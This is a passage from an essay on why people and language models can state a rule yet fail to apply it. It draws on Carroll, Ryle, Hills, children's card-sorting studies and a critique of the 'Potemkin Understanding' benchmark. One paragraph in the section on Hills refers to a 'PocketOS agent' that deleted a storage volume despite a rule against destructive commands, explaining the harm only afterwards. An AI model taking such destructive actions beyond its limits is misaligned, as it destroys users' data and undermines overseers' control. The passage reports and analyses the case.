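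Months later the narrator comes back to find Achilles still writing in a nearly full notebook. The Tortoise thinks they have reached step 1,001, with several million to go.

Carroll didn't state a moral. Nobody published a response in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), but philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic. A common reading is that Achilles confuses premises with rules of inference. A premise is a statement that a person accepts, while a rule of inference permits them to move from some statements to another. If Achilles writes the rule down as one more premise, the Tortoise has a longer list but still hasn't drawn the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer means learning to do something, not only being taught logical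 relations.

Arguably, the Tortoise doesn't really accept C, because accepting "if A and B are true, Z must be true" plausibly includes being ready to conclude Z once you have accepted A and B. Someone who says "I accept it" but never draws the conclusion either fails to infer from what he accepts or doesn't accept what he says he does. In both cases, his statement is weak evidence of what he will do next. A model's reply of "Understood, day first from now on" is likewise weak evidence that it will put the day first.

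Users who get frustrated with a model often end up in Achilles' position. They write "Put the day first", then "Apply the instruction above to every date", then "Before writing a date, check that you have applied the instructions above". These additions can still help, despite Carroll's regress, because extra text in a model's context changes its probabilities at least a little. The entries in the notebook, by contrast, have no effect on the Tortoise, who is determined not to accept the conclusion. The second instruction might halve the model's error rate, but no added sentence can guarantee that the model will apply it.

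### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

Gilbert Ryle had used Carroll's dialogue in a lecture in the 1940s, and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he developed a similar regress about action. He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, on which people act intelligently by first considering a rule or a plan and then carrying it out. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a rule for doing it.
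2. Considering a rule is also something that a person can do intelligently or stupidly, for instance by picking a rule that has nothing to do with the situation.
3. So to consider the rule intelligently, the person must first consider another rule, about which rules to consider, and so on without end.
4. Nobody could complete an endless series of considerations before acting, yet people do act intelligently.
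5. So people can do some things intelligently without considering a rule first.

This argument is convincing against the view that *every* intelligent act requires consulting a rule first, but it has no force against the claim that consulting rules is often useful. Ryle could agree that pilots are safer for reading through a checklist before take-off, as long as they can use it without consulting another checklist on how to do so.

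A model that writes "The user wants the day first" before giving a date has done something like consulting the rule, and this may well help. But it has to write that sentence at the right moment, and the date must then match it. An agent with a hundred standing instructions has a harder task because it must recall the relevant one. Adding "always check which instructions apply" leaves the same problem, since the agent must also recall that instruction at the right moment.

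Ryle concluded that knowing *how* to do something is different from knowing *that* something is true. He thought that a boy who could only recite the rules of chess wouldn't know how to play, while one who had learned by watching others, and normally made the permitted moves, would know how even if he had never heard the rules. For Ryle, know-how consists of dispositions to do the right thing in many situations, including correcting one's own mistakes and adapting to new circumstances.

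In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued the opposite, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They say the regress never starts because people can use what they know without a separate act of considering it. In an example they borrow from Carl Ginet, you open a door using your knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open it, but you don't normally have to tell yourself so.

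Stanley and Williamson's own account is that a person knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding, $w$, such that the person knows that $w$ is a way for them to ride a bicycle. This condition seems too easy to meet. Suppose Hannah, who can't ride, watches John cycling past while a friend points at him and says truthfully, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." She would then know that John's way of riding is a way for her to ride, but she still couldn't do it. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she has to think of $w$ under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about it suited to guiding action.

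They compare this with thoughts about oneself. A man looks in a mirror and sees someone whose trousers are on fire, but doesn't realise that he is seeing himself. He knows that the man in the mirror has burning trousers, but he does something about it only when he thinks "*my* trousers are on fire". Both thoughts are about the same man and the same trousers. If thinking of the same fact in a different way can change so much what someone does, Hannah and John might also differ in how they think of a fact.

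John Koethe and other critics suspected that the practical mode of presentation is just Ryle's know-how under a new name. If Hannah lacks this mode whenever she lacks the disposition to ride, and gains it once she has learned, it is unclear what the mode explains. Stanley and Williamson grant that the practical mode involves certain dispositions, but they deny that know-how is the same as ability. They say a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play.

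In the date example, Ryle and his opponents can agree that the model stated the rule correctly and didn't follow it. Ryle would say that it had a truth without the corresponding know-how. Stanley and Williamson could say that, like Hannah, it had the truth in the wrong form. Nobody could tell these descriptions apart by counting the dates it got wrong, and neither includes a mechanism for predicting how often the mistake should happen.

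Their examples are more useful for interpreting tests. If calendar software automatically rewrote "14 March" as "March 14", the model would resemble the armless pianist, and an evaluator would have to look at what the model wrote before the software changed it. A model may also have used the user's request even if its reasoning text never mentions the date format, just as, in Ginet's example, people open doors without reciting how doors work.

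### Hills's abilities

A user who asks a model "do you understand?" may care more about whether it has grasped the reason for the correction than whether it can do the task. Knowing the reason may not be enough to understand it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a standard example in which a child is told that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why there was a fire but can't explain how faulty wiring starts one.

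Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that the child lacks a set of abilities. Hills holds that someone who understands why a fact $p$ is true believes that $p$ and that $q$ is the reason for it, and in the right circumstances can do six things. In the table, $p$ is the fact that the meeting date should read "14 March", and $q$ is the fact that the user asked for the day first. $p'$ and $q'$ are a similar fact and its reason.

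| Ability | In the date example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why $p$ | The user says that "March 14" is wrong because of the earlier request, and the model responds to that reason |
| Explain why $p$ in one's own words | The model explains the correction without copying the user's sentence |
| Conclude that $p$ from the information that $q$ | From the request, the model works out that the date should be "14 March" |
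| Conclude that $p'$ from the information that $q'$ | From another user's request for the year first, the model works out that the date should be "2026-03-14" |
| Given $p$, identify $q$ as the reason | The user says that "14 March" is right here, and the model cites the request, not a guess about which country the user lives in |
| Given $p'$, identify $q'$ as the reason | The user says that "March 14" is right in a newspaper headline, and the model explains that a quotation should stay as it was |

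The reply "You're right, you asked for the day first" is some evidence that the model can follow an explanation. It is weaker evidence that the model can explain the correction in its own words, since the user has just supplied the reason. It provides no evidence about the year-first request or the headline. To find out whether the model understood the correction in Hills's sense, an evaluator would have to ask about those separately, ideally in conversations where nobody had already given the answer.

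The wrong date doesn't show that the model lacks any of these abilities. They are abilities to follow and give explanations and to draw conclusions, and a model might correctly conclude in its reasoning text that the date should be "14 March" but still write "March 14" in the answer. People do much the same when they understand why they should stop smoking but light another cigarette. To find out where the model goes wrong, the user could have it state the correct form of each date before writing the invitation. If it states the wrong form, it hasn't drawn the conclusion from the request. If it states the right form but then writes the wrong one in the invitation, it has drawn the conclusion but not used it.

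Hills's phrase "in the right circumstances" also leaves room for slips. A person who understands why a proof works can still fail to follow it when tired, and one wrong date in twenty would hardly show that a model lacks an ability. Hills doesn't say how many failures would. Wei treats understanding as a matter of degree, with stricter standards in some contexts than in others. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding the orbit in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. It seems reasonable to let the standard for corrections vary with context too. One slip in twenty may be tolerable in a draft invitation, but not in commands that delete customer records.

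Not everyone accepts that understanding why requires anything beyond knowledge. Paulina Sliwa, in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), argues that to understand why something is so is simply to know why it is so. She could say that the child in the fire example knows only a small part of why the house burned. Even so, Hills's list would be a practical way to find out how much someone knows. (Hills wrote about people, and other philosophers have since proposed accounts of understanding designed for AI.)

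The list also helps to describe the PocketOS agent more exactly. After the deletion, the agent explained why deleting a volume was at least as bad as the git commands its rule prohibited. This is some evidence that it could identify the reason in a similar case once Crane had made clear that the action was wrong. Before the deletion, Crane needed it to conclude from the purpose of the git rule that it shouldn't delete the volume. Someone could test whether it can do this by returning it to the moment before the deletion and asking whether any of its rules were relevant to what it was about to do, although the question would be a strong hint.

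## Children and patients who state a rule and break it

Asking an agent whether any of its rules apply to its next step prompts it to look for one. Developmental psychologists had a similar problem with three-year-olds, many of whom can say where a card should go under a new rule and then put it somewhere else. This at first seemed to be good evidence that a person can know a rule without using it. Other researchers then tested whether answering the questions was easier than sorting the cards.

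### Sorting by the old rule

In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, an experimenter puts a picture on each of two trays, say a blue rabbit on the left and a red boat on the right, and gives a child cards showing red rabbits and blue boats to sort. In the colour game, a red rabbit goes on the right, with the red boat. In the shape game, it goes on the left, with the blue rabbit. Every card matches one tray by colour and the other by shape, so a child who uses the wrong rule always picks the wrong tray.

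*The development of executive function in early childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reviews the early results. In the first study to use the standard version (Frye, Zelazo and Palfai, 1995), children sorted five cards by one feature and then five by another. The experimenter told them the current rules on every trial. All the children sorted correctly before the switch, but afterwards 65 percent of the three- to four-year-olds failed, while 75 percent of the five-year-olds passed.

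The children who failed were consistently following the old rule, not guessing. A child passed by sorting at least four of the five cards correctly and failed by getting at least four wrong. A child who picked trays at random would fall between those two groups 62.5 percent of the time, and would get all five right or all five wrong only about 6 percent of the time. No child fell in between, and 89 percent of the results were all right or all wrong.

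A later study, *Development of reference assignment in children*, found much the same pattern. Only 5 of the 20 three-year-olds switched, compared with 16 of the 24 five-year-olds, so a third of the older group still failed.

In "An age-related dissociation between knowing rules and using them" (1996), Zelazo, Frye and Rapus studied three- to four-year-olds who kept sorting by colour after the rule had changed to shape. When asked where the boats and the rabbits go in the shape game, the children almost always pointed to the right places. But when the experimenter then told them to play the shape game and gave them a rabbit, nearly all of them sorted it by colour.

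The other experiments in the 1996 paper ruled out some simple explanations. Children kept to the old rule even if they had sorted just one card by it, so the cause was probably not a long-practised habit. They also did so in a version where they kept their hands still on painted prints and said whether each card went in Ernie's box or Big Bird's. A child would say that rabbits go in Ernie's box in the shape game, and a moment later that a particular red rabbit goes in Big Bird's.

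Jacques and colleagues (1999) removed the need to sort by having children judge a puppet's sorting instead. Three- to four-year-olds said the puppet was right when it kept using the old rule and wrong when it switched correctly. Wittgenstein's pupil would likewise have marked his own 1004 as correct. The children also called the puppet wrong when it switched rules without being told to, so they weren't simply for or against the old rule. Their judgements of the puppet closely matched their own sorting, which would be odd if they knew the right answer and just couldn't stop themselves from sorting by the old rule.

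### Milner's patients

The general term for this behaviour is perseveration, continuing an old response after the situation or the rule has changed. It can be as simple as repeating a movement. Luria and colleagues described patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, who were supposed to draw one circle but sometimes drew dozens.

Brenda Milner's 1963 study of patients with frontal damage used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The patient has to match cards to four others that differ in the number, colour and shape of the figures on them. The patient works out the matching rule from the experimenter's feedback alone, and after a run of correct answers the experimenter changes the rule. Patients with prefrontal damage often kept sorting by the old rule even though the experimenter told them they were wrong.

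Milner and other clinicians also described patients who could say what the test required while they continued to sort incorrectly. This resembles what the three-year-olds did, but it is harder to interpret. There are only three features to choose from, so a patient who thinks aloud will probably mention the right one eventually. To show a gap between saying and doing, the patient would have to name the right rule for a card and then sort that card by another rule, more often than would happen by chance. Zelazo and colleagues add that a person can fail the Wisconsin test at any stage of solving the problem, including working out the rule, whereas in the children's test the children are told the rule. Perseveration on the Wisconsin test is also not a reliable sign of frontal damage, since some patients with such damage do well on it and some with damage elsewhere do badly.

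### Putting the conflict into the question

Munakata and Yerys, in "All together now" (2001), noticed that a child needs only one rule to answer the question but has to choose between two to sort the card. "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" mentions only a shape. A card with a red truck on it also has a colour, and under the old rule that colour belongs in the other tray.

They therefore added the missing feature and asked, "Where do the red trucks go in the shape game?" Three- to four-year-olds often got this question wrong too, and the gap between their answers and their sorting disappeared. Zelazo and colleagues, two of whom had run the 1996 study, accept that this shows limits to what the children knew, and conclude that the complexity of the inference matters, not whether the child responds with words or with a card.

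Older children do the same thing in a task without cards. *When simple things are meaningful* (Blackwell, Cepeda and Munakata, 2009) describes six-year-olds who first judged from a speaker's words whether she was happy or sad, and then had to judge from her tone of voice. Many kept going by the words, although they could answer simple questions about the rule for tone. When the questions included both words and tone, they made the same mistake in their answers.

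*When seeing is knowing* (2012) raises a different doubt, that the simple questions may not test memory of the rule at all. A child asked "Where do the trucks go?" can look for the tray with a truck on it. In this study, children who failed the sorting did use the pictures to answer, and they guessed when the pictures were gone. They may still have known something useful, such as that matching things go together. But a correct answer given with the pictures in view is weak evidence that they had the new rule in mind.

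Zelazo and colleagues ran a version of the task in which children sorted red and blue cards by colour, and then sorted yellow and green cards with new pictures by shape. The old colour rule did not apply to the new cards, and most children switched successfully.

| | Old rule gives no answer | Old rule gives a competing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" Almost always right | "Where do the red trucks go in the shape game?" Often wrong |
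| Sorting a card | A yellow flower, after a colour game with red and blue cards. Usually right | A red rabbit, after a colour game with red and blue cards. Usually wrong |

The results differ more between the columns than between the rows, although they come from separate experiments with different children. One other version fits this pattern less well. When Zelazo and colleagues changed the colours but kept the rabbits and boats, children found the switch as hard as in the standard test, although the old rule didn't cover a green rabbit. Ignoring the shapes in the first game probably made it harder for the children to use them in the second.

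### What an equally hard test requires

The "red trucks" question matters for any test of a describe-use gap, a difference between how well someone states a rule and how well they apply it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that children answer 95 percent of the simple questions and 35 percent of the "red trucks" questions correctly, and sort 30 percent of the cards correctly. Of the 65-point difference between the simple questions and the cards, 60 points come from adding the conflict, leaving only 5 for the difference between answering and sorting.

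"Equally hard" has to mean that the questions and the cards share the features that affect difficulty, not just that the scores come out equal. A researcher could remove any gap in scores by making the questions harder until children failed them as often as they failed the cards. Munakata and Yerys identified a feature that the cards had and the questions lacked, and added it to the questions. Researchers may also need to match other features, such as the number of possible answers (with two trays, a guesser is right half the time) and any pictures or wording that give the answer away.

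One could object that a child who answers "Where do the red trucks go in the shape game?" is applying the rule, in words, to a particular kind of card rather than stating it. If so, the children in the 1996 study did show a gap between stating a rule in general and applying it to a case, and Munakata and Yerys showed that it hardly matters whether the child applies the rule by speaking or by sorting. Their results fit this description as well as they fit the claim that the gap was never real.

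An evaluator can avoid the dispute by separately measuring whether the model can state the rule, apply it to a case in words, and act on it. The user can separate the last two by having the model state the correct form of each date before it writes the invitation, as suggested earlier. To measure the first as well, the user only has to ask the model beforehand which date order it is supposed to use.

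People can state a rule and break it seconds later, however one describes the gap between what they say and what they do. This is relevant to the claim, discussed in the next section, that no human would fail as models do.

Younger children have trouble even with their first rule, so conflict with an old rule doesn't explain every such failure. In *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* (1991), Zelazo and Reznick asked children to sort cards by whether the object on each belongs inside or outside the house. Children aged 31 and 33.5 months could often say whether a snowman belongs inside or outside, but they did worse at putting the card in the right box. Three-year-olds did equally well at both tasks. In a second experiment, children of about 32 months who had help remembering the rules sorted no better than those who didn't.

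These two tasks weren't equally hard either, since sorting also requires the child to remember which box is for outside things. But in a 1995 study that Zelazo and colleagues describe, the experimenter reminded 32-month-olds which box was which, told them the card showed something that goes outside, and rewarded correct answers with stickers. The children still couldn't sort systematically, and when they made a mistake, they had usually chosen the same box as for the previous card.

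### Reflection, memory and inhibition

Zelazo and Frye think that the three-year-olds who fail have both rules but don't reflect on how they are related. To switch reliably, a child needs a higher-order rule that says when to use each pair:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{colour game} &\rightarrow (\text{blue} \rightarrow \text{left};\ \text{red} \rightarrow \text{right}) \\ \text{shape game} &\rightarrow (\text{rabbit} \rightarrow \text{left};\ \text{boat} \rightarrow \text{right}) \end{aligned}$$

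Without the part on the left of each line, a child has four separate rules, two of which send a red rabbit to different trays. The child's choice between them then depends on things like the wording of the question or what the child did last. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules* describes the change at about age four as access to a higher level of consciousness, but the sorting results show only that children start to coordinate the rules.

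This theory predicts that the difficulty comes from conflict between rules, not their number. Zelazo and colleagues tested this by giving children four rules that never conflicted on any card, for instance two about colours and two about shapes. Three- to four-year-olds usually did well, so they don't fail the standard test just because they can't hold four rules in mind.

Morton and Munakata also attribute the failures to memory, but to its strength rather than its capacity. They built a small neural network that performs the sorting task using two kinds of memory. The first is in the connections that sorting by colour strengthens, which bias the network towards colour later. The second is in units that hold the current rule by keeping each other active, and this activity can overcome the bias if it is strong enough. With weak connections among these units, the network sorted correctly at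 first but kept to the old rule after the switch, as three-year-olds do. When Morton and Munakata strengthened those connections, the network switched to the new rule.

Some made-up numbers show how this could produce a gap. Suppose a child needs a rule strength of 1 to answer the simple question, but more than 5 to beat the old rule when sorting a red rabbit. A child whose memory of the new rule has strength 3 will answer correctly and sort wrongly. A single memory could therefore produce the gap, without separate stores of knowledge for talking and acting.

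Children who switch should therefore also answer the simple questions faster, because they remember the current rule more strongly. Blackwell and colleagues tested this with 42 five- and six-year-olds. On a harder sorting task with three features, 30 of the children kept using the old rule and 12 switched. All of them then had to tap either stripes or dots on a screen, as instructed, as quickly as they could. The pictures had no second feature to ignore. The switchers were faster, even after Blackwell and colleagues adjusted for age and general speed.

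In a hide-and-seek game that depended on slow learning, the switchers took about as many turns as the perseverators to find the better hiding place (roughly 20 and 18), which suggests that the switchers weren't just brighter or keener. This supports the memory account fairly well, but there were only 12 switchers, and the correlation doesn't show that strengthening a child's memory of a rule would make that child switch.

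On the inhibition accounts, the children fail because they can't suppress something. In one version, they know what to do but can't hold back a practised response. If so, they should judge the puppet correctly, but they don't. This version also fits poorly with Perner and Lang (2002), in which children who had put horses with the horse and fish with the fish had little trouble when the experimenter told them to do the reverse, even though they had to override a response they had just practised.

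Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond argue that children fail to suppress their attention to the old feature. A child who has been attending to colour keeps seeing a red rabbit as a red thing when the game calls for a rabbit. This can explain both the puppet and the "red trucks" question, since the word "red" pulls attention back to colour. It also predicts that naming the new feature should help and that reminders of the old one should hurt. When Kirkham and colleagues had three- to four-year-olds label the cards themselves, 78 percent passed. When the researchers left the sorted cards face up instead of face down, four-year-olds, who normally pass, tended to fail. Labelling may help less after children have already failed, since only about a third of such children in a study by Towse and colleagues sorted correctly after labelling.

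These results don't settle the choice between attention and memory, because saying "rabbit" could also strengthen the child's memory of the shape rule. Blackwell and colleagues argue that their results with stripes and dots favour memory, because the pictures contained nothing to suppress. They also think the reflection account can't explain the difference in speed, since tapping stripes requires no higher-order rule. They don't rule out that inhibition plays some part, and a supporter of the reflection account could say that children need both a strong memory of the rule and a grasp of when it applies. By 2003, Zelazo and colleagues had added to their theory that old rules can stay active and ignored ones can be suppressed, which brought it closer to its rivals.

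Each of these explanations must also account for how long the effect lasts. Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, had preschoolers sort by one rule and waited a week or a month before giving them the second. Even after a month, and with explicit instructions, 70 percent sorted by the first rule. The children are very unlikely to have kept their attention on the cards' colour for a month. A lasting change of the kind Morton and Munakata built into their network seems more plausible, perhaps one that seeing the same cards reactivates.

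However, *Dual Routes to Cognitive Flexibility* reports that training based on theories of learning was highly effective in teaching three-year-olds to switch rules. If children that young can learn which rule goes with which game, their failures can't be due only to a part of the brain that hasn't matured.

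## Models that define a concept and misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. GPT-4o correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "shout" does. GPT-4o put "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

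According to Mancoridis and colleagues, no human would give this combination of answers. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake Potemkin villages, and argue that exams written for people may not show whether a language model understands anything. The three-year-olds who said where the rabbits go and then put one in the wrong tray don't refute the claim about humans, because it concerns people who can define a concept such as a haiku. But the claim still needs evidence from such people.

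### Interpretations and keystones

Examiners use a few questions to judge how someone would answer many others. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so an examiner can find it quickly.

To make this precise, they take the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all strings relevant to a concept, which for the haiku would include possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation is a function that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0):

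$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$$

One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that a person might have, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ is a minimal set of strings such that

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

A person who gets everything in a keystone set $S$ right must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in $S$ right but its interpretation of the concept, $f$, differs from the correct one, $f^*$. Each string on which the two interpretations differ is a potemkin.

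Suppose, to take an invented case, that people only ever have three ideas of what a haiku is:

| | Accepts the 5-7-5 definition | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem | Accepts a 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the correct idea | Yes | No | No |
| Person who thinks it is 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Person who thinks any three lines will do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | Yes | No | Yes |

The definition is a keystone on its own, because only the person with the correct idea accepts it. The model also accepts the definition but then accepts the 4-4-4 poem, which makes the poem a potemkin. An examiner who asked only about the definition would judge all three people correctly but would wrongly conclude that the model understands the concept.

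Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people can have exactly the same set of interpretations, or $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. It would be enough if people could have every interpretation that models can have. The conclusion matters because developers often test models on school and medical exam questions.

The definitions don't allow for slips. A tired person can miscount syllables and still know what a haiku is, but under these definitions a single wrong answer means a different interpretation. It is also unclear which interpretation GPT-4o had of ABAB, since it used "soft" and then rejected it, and an interpretation is a function that gives only one value for each string. Mancoridis and colleagues deliberately leave open how to translate a model's output into 0 or 1.

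The most serious difficulty is that, by definition, people can't have potemkins. If someone could define a haiku but not recognise one, the definition would never have been a keystone. So the framework can't show that models differ from people until someone has established that people who can define a concept can also use it.

### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues treated definitions as the keystones and chose 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the slant rhyme, a near rhyme. Nine came from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, where no player can do better without another doing worse. The other eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, where someone carries on with a thing because of what they have already put into it. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 percent of the 224 definitions to be correct. They then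 gave the models three kinds of task that involved using the concepts:

- **Classify.** The model says whether an example is an instance of the concept. The examples included poems, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases.
- **Generate.** The model produces an instance that meets extra conditions. One sample prompt asks for an example about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
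- **Edit.** The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept or stops being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where a model that flips a coin is right half the time, the researchers double that share:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

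The rate for these yes-or-no questions is double the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 0.55 means that 27.5 percent of the answers were wrong. The rates for generating and editing aren't doubled.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong | Lowest and highest rate for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1), 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude-3.5), 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
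| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude-3.5), 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

(The main results in the conference version give 0.44 as the overall rate for classification. This must be a misprint, since every one of the seven models scored higher, and the appendix has 0.55.)

Doubling the classification errors is reasonable because half of a model's guesses will be right. If a model can answer 45 percent of the questions and guesses on the other 55 percent, it will get 27.5 percent of all the questions wrong, and doubling that gives the 55 percent on which it guessed. This makes classification easier to compare with writing a haiku, where guessing hardly helps. But doubling assumes that a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, and it makes classification look like the hardest task when it produced the fewest wrong answers. A reader who sees 0.55 described as a percentage of questions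 answered incorrectly will also think that the models got more than half of them wrong.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling inflates the numbers and gives a table with every rate halved. Halving is correct for classification but wrong for the other two tasks. For example, Qwen2-VL's rate for generating examples of biases was 0.27, which matches 3 wrong responses out of 11, and half that rate would mean 1.5 wrong responses.

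The rates also vary widely by subject. The average rate for generation across the seven models is about 0.71 in game theory, 0.40 in literary techniques and 0.16 in psychological biases. Claude-3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of biases, whereas Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. The overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

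One could object that a correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen them apply it a few times. They therefore ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly to pass, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about the same concept. The share of concepts "understood" in this sense rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra examples, which they call a modest gain.

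Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, though. A model that got each question right 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet it only about 20 percent of the time, and a model that was right 91 percent of the time would meet it about 39 percent of the time. So the low numbers are compatible with a model that is usually right. The rise from 0.19 to 0.40 suggests that a few worked examples are a noticeably better test than a definition.

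### Models that reject their own examples

A model that gets haikus wrong might have a stable but mistaken idea of them, like Wittgenstein's pupil with "+2", or it might have no stable idea. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model what it had written and asked whether the text was an instance of the concept. They use "incoherence" for the rate at which a model's answers disagreed with what it had set out to write, and double it in the same way.

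Models' scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.64. The lowest was for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes reasoning text before it answers, which contradicted itself about 1.5 percent of the time. The highest was for GPT-4o, which did so about 32 percent of the time. The overall score was 0.22, or 11 percent. On game theory, Claude-3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than if it had judged its own examples at random.

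Earlier studies had also checked models against themselves. In 2023, Li and co-authors proposed measuring generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model accepts its own answer when asked to judge it. An incoherence score of 0.22 corresponds to a consistency of 89 percent. West and co-authors published "The Generative AI Paradox" the same year, and it is probably the study that the journalist Ananya describes without naming in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. The researchers asked GPT-4 and other models questions about AI-generated text and images, and the models frequently answered wrong. Co-author Nouha Dziri told Ananya that this is a paradox compared with humans, who have to understand something before they can generate the right text about it.

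The generative AI paradox is about models that produce things they can't answer questions about. On the potemkin benchmark, models were instead wrong more often when generating examples than when judging them, but the comparison is unfair because the generated examples had to meet extra conditions.

Mancoridis and colleagues take the incoherence scores to show that potemkins come from conflicting ideas of a concept as well as mistaken ones. That fits GPT-4o's rhyme, but it doesn't explain the differences between models very well. Qwen2-VL had the highest potemkin rates for classification and generation, yet its incoherence was only 0.13. Claude-3.5 had the lowest rate for generation, and its incoherence was 0.61. Qwen2-VL's mistakes may have been mostly stable. It may also have written simple examples that were easy to recognise later, and made mistakes on harder ones written by people.

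A low score isn't evidence of understanding either. Wittgenstein's pupil would have scored zero.

### The automated estimate

Mancoridis and colleagues also developed a procedure that needs no human labels for each new question. It starts from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that, according to Ananya, covers 57 topics. When a model gets a question right, the model writes five related questions, answers them and then grades its own answers in separate queries. It also rewrites each answer to contain a subtle error and grades that version. Every grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62 after doubling, so about 31 percent of the grades differed from the expected ones.

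They call this a lower bound on the true rate. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and they count either as a failure to understand the concept. If the model accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the failure, so the true rate should be higher.

The argument works if we want to know how often at least one of the two steps went wrong, and if every mistake is a misunderstanding. It doesn't work for the share of wrong answers. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a model answers 10 percent of the questions wrongly and also misjudges 10 percent of the answers, independently of whether they are right. Leaving aside the answers with errors added on purpose, it will reject

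$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.18$$

or 18 percent of its answers, although only 10 percent are wrong. Doubling turns this into 0.36, for a model that is right nine times out of ten at both steps.

In their own illustration of this, a model first correctly defines second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then writes a question about two people, A and B, where A's father's grandfather was the brother of B's mother's grandfather, and answers that they are third cousins. When it grades this answer, it wrongly rejects it. The brothers are great-grandfathers of A and B, so the nearest ancestors A and B share are their great-great-grandparents, which makes them third cousins.

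Several other features of the procedure can raise the estimate even when the model hasn't misunderstood the concept. A model told to introduce an error into an answer may fail to introduce a real one, and then rightly accept the answer. The grading instructions require both the answer and its reasoning to be completely correct, so a model might reject a right answer for a small flaw in the explanation. Guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, and a model that passes this way may never have appeared to understand the concept. The procedure also misses some failures, so 0.62 isn't necessarily too high, but these problems mean we can't treat it as a guaranteed minimum.

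The LessWrong post describes another result as puzzling. Models that write reasoning text contradicted themselves less often about their own examples, but they did no better on the automated test, where o3-mini scored 0.66. The two tests may require different skills, since spotting a deliberately subtle error in an answer to an exam question is harder than recognising a slant rhyme you could have written yourself.

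### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They respond to the objection that people would fail too by saying they found no sign of this in the models' mistakes, and they print examples that they think a person who understood the concept would not produce. In one, a model offers "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme, a mistake that a person who knows what a slant rhyme is would be very unlikely to make. But they picked these examples because people wouldn't make such mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the other mistakes people would make.

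To support the claim that models fail in an inhuman way, we would need to compare

$$P(\text{correct use} \mid \text{correct definition})$$

for people and for models. The benchmark estimates it only for models. And since the models defined nearly every concept correctly, the condition hardly changes anything. It excludes about 13 of the 224 pairs of model and concept, so a potemkin rate is close to an ordinary error rate (doubled, for classification). A model that got 40 percent of the generation tasks wrong would have a potemkin rate of about 0.40 even if its ability to define concepts had no connection with its ability to use them.

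The LessWrong post argues that the assumption about people is plainly false, because students memorise definitions and typical problems to pass exams without understanding much. But its author guesses that people's error rates would be below 20 to 30 percent, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. Mancoridis and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the post.

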